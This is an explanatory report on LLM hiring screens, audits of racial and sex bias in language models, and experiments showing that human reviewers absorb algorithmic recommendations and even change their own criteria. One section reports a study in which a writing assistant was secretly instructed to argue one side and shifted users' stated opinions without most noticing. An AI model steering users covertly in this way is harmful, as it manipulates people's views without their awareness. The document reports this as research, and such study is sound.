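The developer trains the model on a large body of text and then trains it further to respond in preferred ways. Some developers publish the principles they aim for, as Anthropic did in January 2026 with a constitution for its Claude models. Such general principles don't specify how much a career gap should count, but the developer's training affects how the model assesses an application when nobody has given it more specific instructions. Customers don't always accept a developer's continuing influence over a model they use, which is partly what the Pentagon's dispute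 with Anthropic is about.

A vendor that builds a hiring product on the model adds a prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every application. The employer supplies the job description, and the recruiter may add a query, such as a request for people who can start on Monday.

Suppose the screen marks Candidate A down for two years spent caring for a parent. The employer may have asked for continuous employment in the job description, or the vendor may have put a preference for it in the prompt. If neither did, the penalty may come from the model's training, and perhaps nobody chose it. The recruiter sees the same low ranking in all three cases. The employer may not even have written the job description, since some recruiters have a language model draft it.

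*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports an audit in which a short prompt left models to supply nearly all of the hiring criteria themselves. The prompt told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen. The model received the firm, job title, location and date of a real posting, followed by the candidate's profile. It received no job requirements and no instructions on how to weigh education against experience.

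### Audits that change only the name

Gao and colleagues tested whether an applicant's name affected a model's answer. They adapted a method from economics, in which researchers send employers pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the name. Using about 6,000 entry-level postings in the United States, they made 24,024 pairs, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, judged every pair.

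The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That is somewhat more than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with large US employers, on which the audit was modelled. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex differences favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

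These average gaps understate how often a name changed a decision, because decisions in opposite directions partly cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 percent. The candidate with the White name advanced in 953 of those pairs, and the candidate with the Black name advanced in 443.

A criterion can also change without the employer doing anything. If a vendor had replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with the later GPT-4o-mini and kept the audit's prompt, its system would have gone from favouring White names by 2.12 points to favouring Black names by 0.61, even if the job description and the recruiter's instructions stayed the same. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in the later stages of training explain the reversal. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they tested only one model from the 2023 generation. They also conclude that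 bias depends on how a model is prompted, although they used the same prompt throughout.

An earlier audit by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, published in 2024, found a strong preference for White names in a different kind of system. They tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Résumés ranked higher the more similar they were to the job description. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1 percent of the tests and women's names in 11.1 percent. This doesn't contradict the later audit, because ranking résumés by similarity is a different task from answering yes or no about one candidate. An employer therefore can't assume that a finding about one kind of model applies to the kind its vendor uses.

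Name audits also detect only the criteria that they vary. Both candidates in a pair have the same work history, so a model could reject every carer with a career gap and still pass. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage position paper, proposes a broader test, in which researchers create candidates with every combination of several attributes and see how the model's recommendations change. Two levels each of skill, predicted retention and career gap would give eight candidates. The difference between the average scores of the four with a gap and the four without would show how heavily the model weighs a gap, and the researchers could compare that weight with recruiters' preferences. An employer could run such a test before the first real application arrived and learn the model's criteria before approving them, though it might still need the vendor to change them.

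## Experiments on whether reviewers follow the recommendation

If nobody tests a screening model before an employer uses it, the reviewer may be the only person who can stop a bad criterion from affecting applicants. A University of Washington news release cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Experiments are a good way to test such review because researchers control what the software recommends and can compare choices made with and without its recommendations.

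### Ignoring a reliable gauge

Research on automation bias grew out of concern about cockpits. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

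The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no instruction on six of them, and missing one of these events counted as an error of omission. On the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and obeying it counted as an error of commission. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events on which it gave no instruction, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also obeyed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

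Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If the aid's failure rate had not affected how people behaved, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

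Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain these errors well, because the students underrated it. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, but it announced 94 percent. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

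In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that students working in pairs made as many errors as students working alone, and that adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference. Training that explained automation bias and described both kinds of error helped somewhat. Students who received it obeyed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not flag. An employer who adds a second recruiter or a reminder to check the ranking may therefore gain little, although flying a simulator differs from reading applications.

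### Biased advice about equally good applicants

Recruiters have no measure of an applicant that is always right. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied a hiring task with equally qualified applicants, so any consistent preference for one racial group had to come from the participants or the software. They recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform. Eight of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and the other eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

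In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version of the experiment. The résumés indicated race through names and membership of student and community groups. A fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the software never recommended him. Participants who did not choose him had to pick both men from one racial group and one from the other.

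Everyone completed the first round without recommendations. The other three rounds, in random order, had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. Neutral software recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased software recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three embedding models favored White candidates. Kyra Wilson and Caliskan had audited this kind of model for ranking résumés. The researchers used the measured rates in some rounds and reversed them in others.

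The table shows the estimated probability that participants chose two White men and one other.

| Recommendations shown | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate preference for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate preference for the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Other group only | 9% | 14% |

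Participants showed no clear racial preference when they received no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants favoured the same group as the software. Moderately biased software favoured one group about three-quarters of the time, and participants favoured that group about as often. They resisted severe bias only slightly.

The evidence is stronger for severe bias than for moderate bias. Three of the eight comparisons between moderately biased recommendations and the two baselines were not statistically significant. The analysis also excludes 345 rounds in which participants picked the unqualified applicant and another 429 because of an error in how often the software recommended candidates, leaving 1,526 rounds.

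The design also made the advice easy to follow, because a participant who saw no difference between four good applicants lost nothing by letting the recommendation break the tie. The experiment can't show whether participants would have followed the software if it had recommended a visibly worse applicant. Near-ties are common in hiring, though, and software that always breaks them the same way can exclude many people.

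Participants also had little chance to detect the bias. Each person saw severely biased recommendations in only one round. Software that picked two of the four qualified men at random would pick both White men one time in six, so a single screen could not reveal a pattern. In the University of Washington release, Kyra Wilson says that unless bias was obvious, people were "perfectly willing to accept" it. But a person can accept a biased recommendation without being willing to accept bias, because they may see only two plausible candidates.

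Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, here race and social status. Wilson, Sim and colleagues report that taking the test made choices about 13 percent less stereotypical. For example, participants chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for well-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also depended on the status of the job, and there was no clear sign that the test weakened the influence of biased recommendations in particular. The news release's statement that "bias dropped 13%" is therefore too strong.

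Participants' opinions of the advice were also not a reliable guide to how much it affected them. People who rated it as poor were still 44.6 percent less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the software recommended only the other group. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 percent on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3 percent when the bias went against those stereotypes. These exploratory comparisons suggest that people may recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one, so a reviewer could miss a criterion that no human recruiter had used.

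### Professionals who could see the criteria

Most participants in the American study were not professional recruiters, and the software did not explain its choices. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who could see what the software favoured.

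The applicants were real people. Earlier in the study, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

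The professionals first rated how much each characteristic mattered to them and said which type of applicant they preferred. They then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some professionals had no software, some had the fair version and some had the generic one. Those with software saw its preferences in the same format as their own, and the researchers told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. All the professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

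The professionals followed the fair and the generic software to the same limited extent. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The recommendations still affected whom they chose. Without software, they favoured women. With the fair version, this preference disappeared, and with the generic version, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic version also increased discrimination against Italians, but the fair version did not reduce the existing bias by nationality.

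Participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much with software as without it. Suppose that, without software, people who prefer men choose a male applicant ten percentage points more often than people who prefer women. Software that favoured men would make both groups choose men more often, but the gap between them would still be about ten points. This is evidence that reviewers don't simply drop their own criteria when they see a recommendation, at least over 12 decisions, even though the recommendation influences their choices.

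The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. A recruiter who reasons this way might think carefully and still accept a discriminatory ranking because they believe the employer wants it, so paying closer attention would not change the decision. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. They thought they could judge an applicant's circumstances better than it could, but complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the software's, had turned out well.

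The Americans followed the software much more closely than the Europeans, but comparing the two studies can't show why, because they differ in several ways at once. The Europeans had professional experience, a financial reason to choose well, and applicants who differed in ways the reviewers could see. They also saw the software's preferences, which may have given them something specific to disagree with.

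### Giving a risk score too little weight

Following advice closely can be the right choice. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people on an online work platform to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Each participant assessed 25 defendants from real cases with known outcomes. Some saw only a description of each defendant, while others also saw a risk score. The score used age, type of offence, past arrests, convictions and missed hearings, but not race.

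Green and Chen measured how far the score changed people's estimates. For a given defendant, let *c* be the average estimate of people who didn't see the score, *t* the average estimate of people who did, and *r* the score itself. The score's influence is *I* = (*t* − *c*)/(*r* − *c*), which is 0 if people ignore the score and 1 if they adopt it completely. The average influence was 0.61. If people who didn't see the score put a defendant's risk at 30 percent and the score was 50 percent, an influence of 0.61 would raise the average estimate to about 42 percent.

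People gave the score more weight than their own judgment, but would have been more accurate if they had given it even more. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, people without the score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the score alone reached 0.807. Participants couldn't tell how accurate they or the score were. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. But they could generally tell how much the score had influenced them.

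The score also influenced participants' estimates differently for Black and White defendants. When it was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants. Participants went above the score in 30 percent of their estimates for Black defendants and 22 percent for White defendants. This gap came largely from factors such as past arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score had already counted these factors, so participants were counting them twice.

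A recruiter could do the same with Candidate A's career gap. The software may already have marked A down for the gap when the recruiter notices it on the résumé and moves A further down the list. Human review would then give the gap more weight in the criteria than anyone chose.

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" narrowly to mean that people tolerate mistakes by software less than mistakes by other people, and more broadly to mean the unwarranted rejection of good advice. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals in their study showed algorithm aversion, because most would have earned significantly more by following either version of the software every time. The narrow sense doesn't fit this case well, since the interviewees complained that they lacked feedback on whether the software had been right.

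Rejecting a recommendation is unjustified only if the reviewer and the software have the same aim. The software predicted how well people would add numbers or repay money. A professional who rejected its advice to avoid discriminating might earn less but still have chosen well by their own standards. But the wish to avoid discriminating can't fully explain the result, because the professionals rejected the fair version just as often. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, they overrode it partly to favour the kinds of applicants they already preferred.

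### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is a way to stop people from accepting advice without thinking. In a common method, they record their own answer before seeing the recommendation and can then change it. A recruiter could score the 20 visible applicants before seeing the software's ranking.

Asking people to make their own estimate before seeing the score worked fairly well in another experiment with risk scores. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a score to 1,156 people assessing defendants and 732 assessing loan applicants. People assessing defendants averaged 0.750 on the accuracy scale without the score, 0.774 when they saw it alongside the description, and 0.782 when they made an estimate first. Estimating first also produced the smallest racial disparities. The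 racial difference in the score's influence when it pointed to higher risk was 81.5 percent smaller than when people were simply shown the score.

Other plausible improvements were less effective. Explaining which factors had raised or lowered the score did not make people more accurate than showing the score alone. Telling them the outcome after each case made them less accurate, apparently because they began predicting 0 or 100 percent after seeing that each defendant either did or did not break the terms of release. People could not reliably judge the score's accuracy under any of the arrangements.

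Cognitive forcing did not help when the advice became worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests, but set its recommendations to be right 90 percent of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and never in the fourth. Half the physicians saw the recommendation first, and the others had to give their own answer before seeing it.

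The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Only 12.5 percent reported noticing the decline without prompting, and 37.5 percent did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians overrode 58 percent of the recommendations and accepted 42 percent.

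The same people who trusted the AI too much when it was wrong also rejected some of its correct recommendations. In the first block, following every recommendation would have given them 90 percent accuracy, 9 points more than they achieved. They must have rejected between about 10 percent of the correct recommendations, if they always accepted the one wrong recommendation in that block, and about 21 percent, if they always caught it.

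In the last block, physicians who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying results, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The first answers of the physicians who answered first did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Many of these physicians changed a first answer that was correct. Their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they wrongly doubted themselves instead of the system.

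The results from the two experiments are compatible. The risk score was more accurate than the people using it, so they did better the more often they matched it. The heart-sound system got worse until every recommendation was wrong and physicians needed to reject them all. Answering before seeing the recommendation may help people combine their judgment with good advice without protecting them from bad advice. It also gives an employer a useful record of the reviewer's initial judgment, which ordinary review does not.

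The medical trial also has limits. More than a third of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, and nobody had access to a patient or a full medical record. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so the AI's errors were not the only change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which incorrect advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. But it concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how often reliance on AI causes harm in routine practice, or how long the harm lasts.

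### Why a changed choice may not mean changed criteria

These experiments are a good way to test whether advice changes a verdict. The American hiring study randomly varied which group the software favoured, so the large difference in choices must have come from the recommendations. But advice can change a verdict in several ways.

Suppose a recruiter would choose Candidate A without software but chooses Candidate B after seeing B at the top of the ranking. The recruiter may have run out of time and accepted the ranking, while still believing that skill matters most. They may have taken A's low position as a sign that A was likely to leave. They may think the ranking gives retention too much weight but believe that the employer has the right to decide. Or they may have come to give retention more weight themselves, which is the only one of these explanations in which their own criteria changed.

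To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have the recruiter judge new pairs of applicants without the software. A recruiter who had only deferred to it would go back to choosing people like A, while one whose criteria had changed would keep choosing people like B. In each new pair, one applicant would also need to be clearly more skilled and the other clearly more likely to stay, so that a different estimate of either quality could not explain the choice.

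None of the hiring experiments tested whether using the software changes how people judge candidates afterwards. Wilson, Sim and colleagues always put the round without recommendations first, as a baseline, so that round can't show what people would do after using biased software. Gaudeul and colleagues asked people for their preferences before they made any choices and used those ratings throughout. They found that preferences mattered equally with and without software, but this finding concerns how people applied preferences they already had. A change that developed over months of use would not appear in 12 choices.

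The medical trial did collect unaided answers after people had begun using the system, but the researchers had defined what counted as an abnormal heart sound, so a physician who missed a murmur had made a wrong estimate under a fixed criterion. Estimates of whether a defendant will miss a hearing also have a fixed criterion. Whether to detain someone with a 30 percent risk is a different kind of question, which Green and Chen studied in a later experiment, published in 2021.

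The 2019 experiments gave one sign that advice can affect later unaided judgment. Green and Chen found that people who answered before seeing each score gave better first answers than people who never saw scores. In predictions about defendants, their average accuracy was 0.772, compared with 0.750. They seem to have learned from the scores on earlier cases, and may have become better at estimating risk from the same facts, for example by learning how much past missed hearings mattered. A recruiter who saw hundreds of rankings might similarly learn which applicants the software favours.

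## Experiments on whether reviewers' own criteria change

When a judge sees a risk score and detains a defendant they had planned to release, the court record doesn't show whether the score changed the judge's estimate of the risk or the amount of risk the judge will accept. Statisticians call this an identification problem because both explanations fit the data, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

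### Two experiments on sentencing

Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing*, asked 83 criminal law students to recommend sentences for two men convicted of stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery. Robert was a married executive who had stolen from his employer's shops over a long period and replaced the jewels with fakes. William was an unemployed 21-year-old who saw an open display case and grabbed what he could. Students who cared mostly about blame had a reason to punish Robert more, while those who cared mostly about future crime had a reason to punish William more. All the students read these facts, and about half also saw scores that rated Robert "low risk" and William "moderate-to-high risk".

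Of the 43 students who saw no scores, 17 gave Robert the longer sentence, 13 gave it to William and 13 treated them equally. Of the 40 who saw the scores, 8 gave Robert the longer sentence, 23 gave it to William and 9 treated them equally. The scores lengthened William's sentence relative to Robert's by about 20 months, compared with an average sentence of five years. Starr concludes that the scores led some students to give more weight to preventing future crime. But the students may also have underestimated William's risk until they saw his score, and nobody asked them to estimate it. Starr adds that the study was small and that judges may be less suggestible than students.

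Skeem, Scurich and Monahan tested 340 judges with sentencing experience in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020). Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case, which differed in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the judge received risk information. The table gives the probability that judges chose incarceration. Its figures come from extracts in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision making*.

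| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

Skeem and colleagues think that judges without the risk information saw poverty as partly excusing the crime, and that judges with it saw poverty as a sign of future crimes. That would be a change of criteria, because poverty would count against a defendant instead of in their favour. But they also suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to read identical scores as a higher risk when the defendant was poor, which would be a change in their estimate of risk. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also used a borderline case, where judges had a lot of discretion, so the effect may be smaller in cases where they have less.

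Many more studies of risk scores in court have appeared since, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find the literature so fragmented that it is hard to tell what researchers know.

### Comparing decisions at the same perceived risk

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to solve the identification problem. They recruited 2,140 people through an online work platform. About half dealt with defendants awaiting trial and half with applicants for government home improvement loans. Detention prevents some missed hearings and crimes but takes away a defendant's liberty. Refusing a loan avoids a possible default but denies help to the low-income applicants the loans are meant for. A tutorial explained these trade-offs to all participants.

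The method had four steps:

1. Half the participants in each setting saw a risk score for each person, given as a percentage in steps of ten. It came with no advice on what to do.
2. A quarter of the participants estimated risks. The other three-quarters made decisions, either to detain or release a defendant or to refuse or approve a loan. Everyone worked on cases from the same pool of 300 for their setting.
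3. For each case, the researchers averaged the estimates made with the score and, separately, those made without it. Each average drew on about 18 estimates and stood in for the perceived risk behind the decisions.
4. They compared how often people detained or refused at the same perceived risk, with and without the score.

If the score changed only people's estimates, the last step should show no difference. An applicant whose perceived risk was 30 percent would face the same chance of refusal in both conditions.

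Green and Chen did not ask decision-makers directly for their estimates because they feared that the question itwould make them think about risk. Researchers who study only beliefs don't have this problem. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI recommendation. People with extreme beliefs barely changed them when the recommendation agreed and changed them much more when it disagreed. Because the effect of recommendations on estimates can vary this much, a study of criteria has to account for estimates case by case.

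Green and Chen fitted this equation to the decisions in each setting:

log-odds of detention or refusal = *a* + *br* + *cs* + *drs*

Here *r* is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and *s* is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 otherwise. If the score affects only people's estimates of risk, *c* and *d* are both zero. For loans, *c* was 0.74 and *d* was close to zero, so people who saw the score were harsher at every level of risk. For detention, *c* was −1.14 and *d* was 0.27, so people who saw the score were more lenient at low risk and harsher at high risk. The table shows the fitted probabilities.

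| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, score shown | Loan refusal, no score | Loan refusal, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

Take a loan applicant whose perceived risk is 40 percent without the score and 30 percent with it. The chance of refusal rises from 14.7 to 18.8 percent, even though the applicant now looks safer. The lower estimate alone would have cut the chance to 8.7 percent, a fall of 6.0 points. The new weighting then added 10.1 points. Someone who saw only the decisions would find a rise of 4.1 points and might conclude that the score had made the applicant look riskier. (The sizes depend on the order of the steps. If the weighting changes first, it adds 16.0 points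 and the new estimate removes 11.9.)

Something similar happened in the loan data as a whole. The score cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, but the refusal rate stayed about the same, at 22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it.

Green and Chen applied their fitted models to more than 4,000 further cases in each setting. If the score had changed only participants' estimates, they would have refused 14.9 percent of loans. With the new weighting as well, they would have refused 23.2 percent. The paper reports this difference as an 8.3 percent reduction in aid, meaning percentage points. For defendants, the new weighting lowered detention rates by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for White defendants, which widened the gap between the two groups from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Whether this change was for the worse depends partly on how much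 weight one gives to the gap and how much to the number of people in jail.

### How far this shows a change of criteria

The fitted curves also imply a threshold, the perceived risk at which a negative decision becomes more likely than a positive one. The threshold fell from about 69 percent to about 53 percent for loans, but barely moved for detention, from about 46 to 45 percent. The change for detention was in how sharply the likelihood of a negative decision rose with risk.

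The detention result could therefore occur without any change in criteria. For example, without a score, one participant might put a defendant's risk at 20 percent and another at 60. If both would detain anyone above 46 percent, they disagree about this defendant. A score of 40 percent might bring both estimates close to 40, and both would then release. Decisions would follow the average estimate more closely, although neither participant's threshold had changed. Green and Chen considered a related idea, that the score made people more confident in their estimates, and found no rise in reported confidence, but estimates can become more alike without people becoming more confident in them.

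That explanation doesn't work for loans, where refusals rose even at low perceived risk. But reading this rise as a change in criteria assumes that people making decisions held the same risk estimates as people making predictions. Only the predictors earned a bonus for accuracy, so they may have paid more attention to the score. Green and Chen reply that refusals rose for almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell, so the score would have had to push the two groups in opposite directions. Many of those rises could be chance, though, because each applicant received only about 40 decisions in each condition. Their results also support a better reply. Refusals tended to follow changes in perceived risk, so the deciders were not ignoring the score. But on the fitted line, an applicant whose perceived risk stayed the same was still about 7 points more likely to be refused when the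 score was visible. Inattention would not produce that increase, so the loan experiment is the better evidence that a score can change criteria.

Participants did not seem to notice the change. After making their decisions, they divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much they thought each should matter. In the loan setting, the applicant's likelihood of repaying received 41.0 points from people who had not seen the score and 39.3 from people who had, a difference that could be due to chance. On a separate question, people who had seen the score gave less support to basing decisions on risk. The loan participants thus acted as if risk mattered more while saying that it should not matter more, much as Nguyen's account of value capture would predict. The detention participants may have been right that their priorities had not changed.

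All the participants were laypeople who spent about 19 minutes on the task, and their decisions affected nobody. Few are likely to have had a settled view on how much default risk a government lender should accept, and a loan officer with ten years' experience might be harder to sway. But Green and Chen cite research in which framing affected judges about as much as other people and affected financial professionals more strongly. The experiment with 340 judges is also consistent with Green and Chen's result but can't confirm it.

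Professionals also have something to lose by overruling an algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as the default and is averse to departing from it, like a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment. They call this a change in preferences, and show that withholding some recommendations can improve the final decisions. But a judge who detains someone to avoid blame may still think risk is no more important than before, and would probably return to the old standard if the score were removed.

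Green and Chen can't say whether the loan participants would have done the same, because each person saw the score in every case or in none. The evidence for lasting effects comes from simpler tasks. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed, and seeing its answers made their own judgments more biased. But whether the faces are on average sad or happy has a right answer, so these people had learned to make worse estimates.

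### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Researchers have also studied whether people's opinions change after they write with a language model. This is relevant to hiring because some recruiters now use these models to draft job qualifications and interview rubrics.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the side it had been instructed to support.

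Laziness explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. The effect was larger among people who hurried, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

Their stated opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of people who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30 percent of people noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20 percent thought it had influenced their argument.

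Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant persuaded people by argument, because its influence was as strong in the first sentence as in the last. They think it may have interrupted people's train of thought, or that people inferred their opinion from what they had just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) supports the first idea, describing writers who stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop what the AI suggests. Similarly, a recruiter who starts from a drafted rubric would be judging whether "continuous employment" is a reasonable requirement, and might never consider what the job needs.

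A larger follow-up found the same kind of shift on questions that depend more on values, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the follow-up, published in March 2026, tested more than 2,500 people in two experiments. On a five-point scale, people with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people without one. The shift also appeared among participants who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. A disclaimer that the AI might make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

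These experiments show that a tool can change what people sincerely say they think, at least for a few minutes. But they don't solve the identification problem, because someone who comes to oppose the death penalty may have learned of a legal argument against it or may have begun to give mercy more weight. Nobody has run the equivalent of the loan experiment for opinions, which would measure people's factual beliefs as well as their opinions.

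### Finding criteria by grading

People may also change their criteria because they are still working them out. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift". In the study, nine practitioners who had built software on language models wrote automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet and describe each in a sentence. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, asked each practitioner to mark outputs as good or bad, and kept the checks that best matched those marks.

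Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether the model could take "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants had to grade some outputs before they could work out all the criteria they needed for grading.

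Participants may have changed the proper-noun rule because they realised it was too strict for the purpose, or because they lowered their standard to what the model could achieve. The study can't show which, since it had no comparison group and each session lasted about an hour. Six people asked the tool to suggest criteria before doing anything else, and eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised at how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. But few had written down what they wanted first, so they may have recognised their own criteria in the list or adopted the tool's.

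They did edit the list, deleting some suggestions and usually adding one or two criteria of their own. A separate test in the paper suggests this kind of editing is useful. For a set of product descriptions, four checks based on criteria that a person had approved caught 73 percent of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automated system caught 49 percent. Two of the researchers decided which outputs were bad, so the result shows only that the approved criteria came closer to those two people's standards.

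Newer tools leave more of this work to the model. *Rubricon* (2026) has a language model draft five sets of criteria, keeps the set that best separates strong answers from weak ones, then adds and removes criteria after further tests. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model uses a list of criteria to predict experts' comments on pieces of work and rewrites the list where its predictions fail. This could identify standards that experts apply but have never put into words. But if a recruiter's comments already reflect a vendor's fit score, the method will recover the vendor's criteria and present them as the recruiter's.

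### Discovery or influence

Criteria drift suggests a benign reading of all these experiments. People often don't know how much a consideration matters to them until they face a case, so a tool that changes their criteria may be helping them find out what they value. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares its participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more students' work, and to judges who decide as well as they can and keep thinking. A teacher who revises a marking scheme in this way still controls the standard.

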